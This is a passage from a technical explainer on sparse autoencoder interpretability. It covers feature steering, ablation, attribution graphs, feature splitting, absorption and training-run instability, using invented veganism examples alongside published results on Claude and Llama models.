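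Turning a feature down is harder to interpret. Setting it to zero has no effect where it is already inactive, but a negative value pushes the vector away from the feature's direction at every token, which isn't the same as removing the concept. Even setting it to zero may leave some of its direction in the vector. In the worked example, setting the principle feature to zero gives (3.1, 0.06, 0.08), which still contains 0.1 of that direction because the autoencoder underestimated the feature's strength. The concept could also survive in the rest of the remainder or in other features, so the label isn't necessarily wrong if the model can still explain the ethic.

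### Side effects on questions about bias and politics

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had seen no case where a feature's effects differed from what its activating text suggested, though they listed this as a possible problem. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported several such cases. The researchers measured how steering 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and political ideology affected the model's answers on multiple-choice tests. They added a constant amount of each feature's direction instead of fixing the feature's total strength. The two methods are equivalent wherever the feature is inactive.

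They first tried nine strengths between −20 and 20 to find a usable range. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. A test of biomedical questions gave similar results. If these strengths are in the same units as before, the bridge feature at 10× was well outside the range and the transit feature at 5× was at its edge. Some of the strangeness of the bridge feature's outputs may therefore come from general damage to the model, although that feature wasn't among the 29 tested.

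Within the range, many features had the expected effect, but some had effects on other subjects that were as large or larger:

| Feature turned up | Effect on its own subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias score up 10% | age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers up 50% | anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
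| A feature specific to immigration | anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | not reported here |

The figures for political answers seem to be percentage points. If so, the pro-life feature affected answers about immigration more than five times as much as the supposed immigration feature did, although the pro-life feature doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration.

The gender result also shows that a feature's label doesn't indicate the direction of its effect. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's bias score. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender in its answers. More generally, its researchers conclude that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output.

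Some of these side effects may be less damaging than they look. People who oppose abortion are often more conservative on immigration too, and a model trained on their writing could learn that connection. Similarly, turning up a feature for the ethic of veganism might change answers about climate policy even if the feature is labeled correctly. In a small preliminary experiment, Anthropic's researchers found that steering the model with written instructions had side effects comparable to those of steering with features. This suggests that at least part of the problem comes from how the model connects subjects rather than from a fault in the dictionary.

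Overlapping directions could cause side effects as well. In the worked example, the feature for meat dishes is inactive on the sentence about lentils. But clamping the principle feature to 5× and running the changed vector through the encoder gives the meat feature a strength of 4.7, more than the 3.0 for plant-based food. The example exaggerates the overlap because it has only three dimensions, but features for related concepts tend to be close together in real dictionaries too.

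The study had better results with two other features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

The measurements are fairly rough. The researchers estimated the model's answers from ten samples per question, and they steered the question as well as the answer, so the model may sometimes have misread the question. They also tested only 29 features out of millions. Even so, the study clearly shows that to tell whether a veganism feature has an unusually large effect on veganism, a researcher should also measure its effect on subjects such as religion, abortion and gluten-free food, as well as on leather and honey.

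### The replication on Llama 3.1

Outsiders can't repeat the Sonnet experiments, so Ronge and colleagues tried similar ones on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public set of autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Their main example was a layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

The basic method worked for a coffee feature. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and turning the feature up to 2 changed this to coffee. When given a prompt about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast, the model normally answered "100% Arabica coffee", but with the feature at −2 it answered "100% natural". The method also worked for more abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, which turned cheerful openings into sorrowful stories at a strength of 10.

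These strengths aren't multiples of the feature's maximum, so they can't be compared directly with the Sonnet settings. The paper also describes them in two ways. In one, the researchers multiply the feature's existing output, which would leave an inactive feature at zero. In the other, they multiply the feature's direction by the strength, which better fits a coffee feature taking effect in a sentence that hasn't mentioned coffee.

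Other features were less predictable:

- A tennis feature at 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Only at 2 did the model choose tennis.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5, but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8, with the grammar starting to break down at 8.
- A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never to a pigeon.

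Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it often had little effect. This supports Anthropic's choice of a middle layer in Sonnet. It also means that a failure to steer an open model from an early or late layer is weak evidence about Sonnet.

They present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. Each output is also a single 70-token sample, with some randomness in the choice of words. If baseball and soccer were already almost equally likely, a slight push in any direction could have switched them. The robin is harder to explain this way because it appeared at three strengths, though the odd label may be wrong.

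One of their supposed failures shows that steering can test whether a feature's label is right. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down to −20 and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature evidently affects the letters "coff" rather than the drink. If turning down a supposed veganism feature made the model replace "vegan" with "plant-based" but left the argument unchanged, that would likewise suggest the feature affects the word rather than the concept.

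Ronge and colleagues also criticise the bias study's range of −5 to 5. A feature with no effect would leave test scores intact, so good scores don't show that steering works. This objection holds if we consider only the general knowledge test, but the pro-life feature changed answers about abortion by 50 points within the same range, so at least that feature had a large effect.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

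Steering with features should also be compared with simply prompting the model. The AxBench benchmark (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of steering open models towards a given concept, including prompting. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AxBench result as showing that features are unreliable for steering and that simpler methods often outperform them.

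This is decisive for someone who wants vegan recipes from a chatbot, but it matters less as evidence about what a feature represents. The instruction "answer as a vegan would" works on any capable model and doesn't help identify which feature, if any, tracks veganism. Templeton and colleagues likewise say they steered Sonnet to check whether features have the expected effects, not to find the best way of controlling it. The objection still has some force, because if turning up the best veganism feature in a dictionary rarely made a model write about veganism, it would be hard to maintain that this one feature is how the model represents the idea.

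Arad and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for many of the failures. Hoang and colleagues report that Arad's team distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. A feature can be good at one of these roles and poor at the other, so choosing a feature by the text that activates it, as most searches do, can miss the one that would steer best.

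This fits what is known about vegan-related features in open models. The layer 26 feature in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promotes endings such as "-friendly" and "ism", so turning it up might produce fragments of vegan vocabulary rather than an argument about animals. A feature in an earlier layer might be active whenever someone objects to using animals but have little direct effect on the next word. Later layers could still use it, perhaps to infer that Ana wouldn't want a silk scarf for her birthday.

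A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against a feature that passed the contrast tests. A successful test is not enough to confirm a feature either, because a feature could make the model write about veganism without being active when the model reads Sam's view of bees and sheep. Under a standard that Ronge and colleagues adopt from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, the feature must respond reliably to the concept, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output.

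### Effects that vary with the context

Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature pushes the output in one fixed direction, as steering examples can suggest. They used Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Each set of changes can be treated as an arrow, and they tested whether a feature's arrows point the same way.

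The researchers analysed 10,632 features that were involved in recalling which country a city is in and had enough data. Only 25 of them, or about 0.2%, had arrows that mostly shared one direction. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the autoencoder, showed at least some simpler structure, usually involving several directions. The researchers also studied 239 cases of features that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or translating one. Only three of these had a single direction.

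This is less worrying than it sounds for a concept like veganism, because a feature for the ethic ought to make "canvas" more likely in advice about shoes and "oat" more likely in a recipe. Its arrows should therefore point in different directions. Hoang and colleagues explain their copying results similarly, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words. If removing a feature always lowered the score of "vegan" and little else, its arrows would point in a single direction, but it would probably be a feature for the word rather than the ethic.

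However, the study can't show whether the varied effects are appropriate to their contexts, because a feature that disturbed the output at random would also have effects in many different directions. The results also come from one layer of a small model, and from removing features at their natural strength. Turning a feature up to 5× or 10× may have a more uniform effect, as it seemed to with Golden Gate Claude, because the feature overrides much of the context.

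A steering test for veganism needs many prompts, and someone has to read the answers. If the model recommends canvas shoes, leaves honey out of a cake recipe and suggests a cotton blanket instead of a wool one, the answers share almost no words, and the simplest explanation for all of them is that the model is avoiding animal products.

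## Evidence that the model uses the feature in its own reasoning

Steering shows how the later layers respond to a strong artificial signal, but not whether they use the feature at its ordinary strength. Turning up a veganism feature might make a model recommend canvas shoes even if the model normally reaches that recommendation almost entirely through other features.

To test whether a model relies on a feature, a researcher has to turn the feature off on a prompt where it is already active and see what the model can no longer do.

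### Ablation and attribution

Ablation means setting a feature to zero at a token where it is naturally active, leaving everything else alone and running the rest of the model. Templeton and colleagues measure the result with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. They take the logit of the answer they are interested in and subtract the logit of a baseline answer. This difference, *L*, is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers. In the earlier notation, the effect of ablating feature *i* is:

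$$\text{ablation effect}_i = L(\mathbf{x}) - L(\mathbf{x} - f_i \mathbf{d}_i)$$

A positive effect means that the feature raised the answer's logit relative to the baseline's. A feature that raises both logits equally has no effect on this measure, so the choice of baseline determines what the test can detect.

Ablation is slow because each active feature at each token needs its own run. A 20-token prompt with 300 active features per token would need 6,000 runs. Attribution estimates all of these effects from one run forward through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient:

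$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \left( \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L \cdot \mathbf{d}_i \right)$$

The gradient measures how quickly *L* changes as the vector moves in any direction. Its dot product with the feature's direction gives the rate of change along that direction, and multiplying this rate by the feature's activation estimates how much *L* would change if the feature were removed. Unlike ablation, this estimate assumes that *L* changes linearly as the activation falls to zero.

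Templeton and colleagues often used attribution as a shortcut for choosing which features to ablate. To check it, they ablated every active feature on two prompts. Attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.8, but activation correlated with it at only 0.12, so on those prompts a feature's activation strength barely predicted how much it affected the answer.

### Two examples from Claude 3 Sonnet

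The first prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The researchers compared the completion "sad" with "happy". Two features ranked highest by both attribution and ablation. One responds to people expressing a need to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief and was active on "John feels", although the prompt doesn't mention sadness.

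Ranking features by average activation gave a less useful list. Several of the most active features responded mainly to the marker that begins the text. Without those, the feature for needing to be alone still came first, but one of the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the other to the word "alone".

This is the same as the distinction between veganism and the word "vegan". The feature for the word itself was strongly active, but the features that most affected the answer represented what John meant and how he probably felt. Sonnet's early layers presumably still used the word to work out John's meaning, but they may have finished doing so before the middle of the model, where the autoencoder sits.

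The other prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", needed more steps. Sonnet correctly answered Sacramento, and the baseline was Albany, its most likely alternative among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt doesn't name the team, the city or the state, so Sonnet must have supplied them.

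Searching by activation would probably have missed most of these features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature ranked 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which responds to things like local phone numbers, ranked 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions.

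The researchers also asked about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, expecting the answer Boston, because these features might have been related to Bryant in general. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Both questions involved the same player but depended on different features, which is good evidence that Sonnet used the California and Los Angeles features to find the state capital.

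Templeton and colleagues admit the Kobe Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked. With other baselines, they sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography, which may have helped Sonnet answer with a city at all. For some other prompts, they found mostly features for the words of the input or output. They suspect the interesting steps in those cases happened before or after the middle layer.

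Attribution also worked on a request in chat format. When Sonnet refused to explain how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" was a general harm feature that is active on text about drugs, credit card theft, slurs and violence.

### An illustrative test for veganism

A similar prompt for veganism must require knowing more than what vegans eat. An invented example is "Noor is vegan. The best material for her new shoes is", with "canvas" as the answer and "leather" as the baseline.

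Suppose the four-feature dictionary from the earlier example has these activations at the word "vegan", and the gradient of *L* there is (0.1, 0.4, 0.7). The meat feature is inactive. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient · direction | Attribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant-based food | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| the word "vegan" | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
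| avoiding animal products on principle | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The principle feature is the least active of the three but has by far the largest effect. Ablating it lowers *L* by 1.4, which cuts the odds of "canvas" over "leather" to about a quarter of what they were. The word feature slightly raises the odds of "leather", as it might in a real model, because "vegan leather" is a common phrase.

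One prompt isn't enough evidence, since a model could have learned to associate "vegan" with "canvas" from shoe adverts. The next table shows what ablating each feature should do if its label is right and the model uses the vegan ethic to choose the shoes. These prompts are also invented.

| Prompt | Answer and baseline | Word "vegan" | Plant-based food | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Noor is vegan. The best material for her new shoes is" | canvas, leather | small | small | large |
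| "Noor thinks animals aren't ours to use. The best material for her new shoes is" | canvas, leather | none | none | large |
| "Noor's doctor put her on a vegan diet. The best material for her new shoes is" | canvas, leather | small | small | none or small |
| "Noor is vegan. The word for her diet begins with the letter" | V, K | large | small | small |

A large effect from the principle feature on the first two prompts and little effect on the others would support the concept reading. The spelling question is a control, like the question about Kobe Bryant's rivals, because it keeps Noor's veganism but makes the ethic irrelevant. A feature for animal welfare could produce the same result, so the researcher would also need the earlier sentences about hens to rule that out.

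The ablation test is also informative only if the model answers correctly. If the model prefers canvas just as strongly when Noor is on a doctor's diet, it may simply prefer canvas shoes, without doing any reasoning that ablation could reveal.

### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Sonnet experiments link features in one layer to the output, but they don't show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

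The method replaces the model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates what those layers compute using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later layer of neurons. The Haiku version has 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly active features, input tokens and possible outputs. The strength of the link from a source *s* to a target *t* is:

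$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the activation of the source and *w* is its direct effect on the target per unit of activation. This is the earlier attribution formula, but the target is a later feature instead of a difference between answers. The researchers make the direct effects linear by holding fixed the model's attention patterns, which control the earlier tokens it draws information from. They then remove the least influential nodes and group related features by hand. Removing these nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

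One graph shows how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

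This swap is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because general damage to the model could stop it from outputting "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the right capital for another state. A similar test could replace the features for Noor's ethic with features from a prompt about a friend who is allergic to cotton. If the answer changed from canvas to leather for the shoes and from cotton to wool for a scarf, the model would very probably be using those features to determine what she can wear.

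The interventions share a weakness with steering, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than removing them. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which reduced the risk of fitting their interpretation to the results.

### Concepts that work across languages

Other experiments on Haiku tested whether a concept has the same function in different languages, not just whether it is active in them. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three reduced graphs.

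The researchers then replaced the features for finding an opposite with features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with ones for heat, also from English, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The researchers had to set the synonym features to about four times their natural strength to change the answer.

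Haiku somewhat favours English, because the shared features often have stronger direct links to English words. But the swaps show that the later steps can use a concept taken from one language to answer in another. To test this for veganism, a researcher could take the principle features from Noor's English prompt and activate them in a German question about shoes for someone with no dietary or moral restrictions. If the answer changed from "Leder" (leather) to "Leinen" (canvas or linen), it would be hard to explain the change by a feature for an English phrase.

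### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Several of the reasons the graphs failed on the other prompts matter for veganism.

The graphs don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)", but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. If a question offered "(A) leather" and "(B) canvas", the graph could similarly fail to show the role of Noor's ethic, so it's better to have the model name the material than choose a letter.

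The graphs also show only active features by default. But an ethic may work partly by ruling things out, and if Noor's veganism suppresses a feature for recommending leather, the graph will omit it. Ameisen and colleagues found similar suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented name. Comparing the prompt about Noor with one about someone who happily wears leather might reveal which features her veganism suppresses.

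The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model's activity perfectly, and the researchers represent the difference with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led Haiku to refuse.

The replacement model may also reach the same answer through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues measured how strongly the graphs linked pairs of features, and compared this with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the links are good hypotheses but can't replace ablation. Predictions of an intervention's effects also became much less accurate many layers after the intervention.

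### Later work on attribution graphs

Outsiders can now use the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for producing the graphs, which users can explore on Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind then collaborated on replications and extensions. Someone could try the prompts about Noor on a supported open model, although the result wouldn't show how a production model handles them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds another library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

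Grouping features by hand is laborious and leaves room for wishful interpretation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate it. The paper also describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) of whether models plan rhymes. That study requires that features predict the planned word before the model writes it and affect whether the model writes it. A claim that a model represents Noor's ethic before choosing a material could be tested the same way.

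Researchers have extended the graphs to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that process both images and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to image generators and compares them with the effects of ablating one source at a time in the original model. The median rank correlations for three generators were between 0.57 and 0.69. This independent check used a very different kind of model, but it suggests that imperfect agreement with ablation isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

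### When other features compensate

Ablation may underestimate how much the model normally uses a feature. Other active features may already carry the same information, or later layers may respond to the loss by relying more on something else. In the Sonnet setup, the other features in the dictionary keep their strengths when one is ablated, so any new response has to come from later layers.

Suppose a later layer adds the strengths of a principle feature and a feature for cruelty-free products, and raises *L* by the total, up to a maximum of 2. If both features have a strength of 2, ablating either one changes nothing, because the other is enough to reach the maximum. Ablating both lowers *L* by 2. Attribution doesn't help, because a small change to either feature has no effect, so the gradient along both directions is zero. Templeton and colleagues mention AtP*, a refined version of attribution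 that corrects for a similar problem in attention.

Haiku often has several routes to an answer, and Lindsey and colleagues describe such parallel mechanisms as the norm. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary. But suppressing one of several parallel routes can still have a large effect. In a small 18-layer model that correctly says Michael Jordan plays basketball, suppressing either the features for Jordan or those for sport strongly affected the answer but changed the other group comparatively little.

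Compensation therefore makes only small ablation effects ambiguous. If ablating the principle feature makes the model choose leather for Noor, the model was relying on that feature despite any compensation. If the answer stays the same, the researcher can ablate related features together, at every token where they are active, and check whether later features that promote "canvas" remain active. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many nearby tokens, so removing it from only one may leave it active on the others.

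However, compensation shouldn't be used to excuse every failed test. If the model still chooses canvas with the whole group removed, anyone who claims the model was using the ethic needs to identify what compensated for the loss.

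## Whether the concept has one feature or many

If removing one feature doesn't change a model's answers but removing a group of related features does, the model may not represent the concept with a single feature. Searching for "the veganism feature" assumes that there is only one. The number of features a dictionary gives to veganism depends partly on the model, but also on the dictionary's size, the sparsity penalty and even the random seed used in training.

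### One feature becoming several

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary. It split into two features in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. The number of live features grew about twelvefold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, so San Francisco's share of them barely changed.

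Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues, cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), doubled the size of a dictionary and estimated that only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as before with fewer features active at once.

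Veganism might split in a similar way. The features and sentences in this table are invented.

| Narrower feature | Sentence that activates it |
|---|---|
| diet | "The hospital kitchen can do a vegan lunch on Fridays." |
| ethics | "She says that taking honey from bees is theft." |
| products | "The glue in these boots contains nothing from an animal." |
| identity | "I've been vegan for ten years, and so has my husband." |

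A single feature in a smaller dictionary might be active on all four kinds of sentence. Suppose a researcher tests 50 sentences of each kind, and each narrower feature is active on every sentence of its own kind and on no others. Each feature's sensitivity to veganism as a whole would be only 25%, although the four together would cover every sentence.

This split would be useful to someone trying to separate the ethic from the food. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to find. It would be worse if a dictionary had features for refusing honey, refusing wool and avoiding zoos, but none for the principle behind all three. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the missing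 general concept may be the one the model uses.

The features' directions can still share a component that represents the general idea. Suppose each of the four directions is 0.8 times a shared vegan direction plus 0.6 times a direction of its own, where the shared direction and the four individual ones are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Any two of the features then have a cosine similarity of 0.64, and the average of all four has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the shared direction. A researcher could steer along that average even though no single feature represents the general idea.

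Two features can have similar directions without working together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the similarity of two features by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. If the diet and ethics features are never active on the same token, this measure is zero despite their similarity of 0.64, and the two features cover different cases rather than jointly describing the same one.

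### Silence on "vegan cheese"

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but does not activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. Chanin and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

As an invented example, let **v** be a direction for veganism in general and **c** a direction for whatever sets vegan cheese apart from other vegan subjects. Both have length 1, they are at right angles to each other, and the text "vegan cheese" produces the vector **v** + **c**.

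With one feature for each direction, both are active at strength 1 and the penalty is 2λ. If the cheese feature's decoder vector is instead **v** + **c**, which has length √2, that feature can reconstruct the whole vector alone. The penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good, so training favours this solution. The general feature must then be inactive for vegan cheese, which an encoder direction of **v** − **c** achieves by giving 1 for other vegan subjects and 0 for vegan cheese.

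Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's feature for the more general one did not activate if the narrower one was present.

They also found it in Gemma 2 2B. One layer 3 feature looks like a good detector of words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. The "short" feature is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general feature is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

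The researchers tested whether the model used this contribution by asking it for the word's first letter. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then used a probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples, to remove the feature's "starts with S" component. After that, ablating the feature had no significant effect. The model could still identify the letter, but it relied on a feature that nobody would have labelled "starts with S".

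They measure how often this happens in three steps:

1. Find the feature that best predicts a letter, and add further features as long as each raises F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Any extra features count as splits.
2. Collect the words that all of these features miss but the probe classifies correctly.
3. Ablate the features active on each of those words. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.

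$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. They chose the measure's thresholds by inspection and think it probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several narrower features together take the place of the general one and cases where the general feature activates weakly but still activates. Nobody has published such a measurement for Sonnet, whose largest dictionary is about 500 times the size of the largest Gemma dictionaries in their study.

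Absorption could explain some of the misses in a contrast test. The invented candidate in the earlier worked example was active on only 31 of 50 sentences that express the ethic without the word "vegan". If 15 of the 19 misses concern honey, and one honey feature is strongly active on all 15, absorption is a good explanation. If the misses have nothing in common, the candidate is probably unreliable. Absorption would be harder to measure fully here than for spelling, because the probe would depend on people's labels, and people can disagree about whether a sentence expresses the vegan ethic.

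### Training a dictionary to keep the general feature

One remedy is to change the training so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first few features, the next uses those and some more, and the largest uses all of them. Each has to rebuild the activations by itself:

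$$\text{loss} = |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_1}|^2 + |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_2}|^2 + \dots + |\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m_n}|^2$$

Each reconstruction uses only the first *m* features, and the formula leaves out a small auxiliary term. In the vegan cheese example, suppose the smallest dictionary has the general feature but not the cheese feature. Its squared error is 1 when the general feature is active, because the reconstruction lacks only **c**, and 2 when the feature is inactive, because the reconstruction lacks both directions. This difference in error favors keeping the general feature active on vegan cheese, whatever the larger dictionaries contain.

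In a test on artificial data, the Matryoshka design's general features stayed active alongside the narrower ones, while those of an ordinary autoencoder did not. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design had much less absorption than ordinary designs but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. But as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, the design does not guarantee that the same features will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

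Keeping the general feature active isn't enough for a good hierarchy either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) require that the general feature be active whenever the narrower one is, and that the two tend to get stronger together. A general feature at strength 3.0 on "vegan lunch" and 0.8 on "vegan cheese" would still be active on both, but the cheese feature would have absorbed most of it, which the researchers call soft absorption. They tested current sparse autoencoder designs on visual data and found that the features were a reasonable basis for hierarchies, but that both kinds of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

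Veganism would also be awkward to test this way, because its parts don't form a neat hierarchy. A feature for the vegan diet should be active on the earlier example of the heart patient, but a feature for the ethic should not. A low score for the pair might therefore mean that the proposed hierarchy is wrong even though the features are right.

### Features that appear in only one training run

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If the resulting dictionary of features listed the parts of a model, two training runs on the same model and data should find nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random starting weights.

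They used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, running it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

| Model | Features per dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, two runs | about 33,000 | 42% shared |
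| Pythia 160M, nine runs | about 33,000 | about 35% found in only one run |
| Llama 3 8B, two runs | about 131,000 | 30% shared |

Some of the features that weren't shared were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 at predicting where it was active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

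Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. The older ReLU design used for Sonnet was more stable than newer designs that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies found that ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90% of their features, but those dictionaries were for GPT-2 and smaller than Sonnet's, so the overlap for Sonnet may be lower.

A feature found in one dictionary could easily be missing from another trained on the same model. One dictionary might have a feature for the vegan ethic, while another divides the same texts between features for honey, wool and leather. The difference comes from how the dictionaries were trained, so we can't tell from either result alone how many parts the model uses for the concept. The ethics feature could still be accurate and useful, but we would need more evidence to claim that it is *the* way the model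 represents veganism, or that the model has no such feature because one search failed.

The features in a dictionary also depend on how much data it was trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. In one setup on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data were already close to the reference in reconstruction and in how accurately the best single feature detected a given concept. A veganism feature could therefore detect the concept well and still not reappear in a dictionary trained on more data.

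Low overlap between features can also hide a deeper similarity. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change from run to run carry little of the signal and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. Suppose three vegan features in one run have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another run have:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

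No feature in the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the second, so by the usual threshold none is shared. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, which a researcher would miss by comparing the features one by one instead of as groups.

The best way to check this for veganism is probably to train several dictionaries, run the same search on each, and apply the same contrast tests to the features it selects. Comparing features by direction alone can be misleading, even for a single feature. For example, the general direction **v** and the absorbed version **v** + **c** have a similarity of 0.71, which barely passes the threshold, even though the two features could be active on quite different texts.

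### Curves and regions

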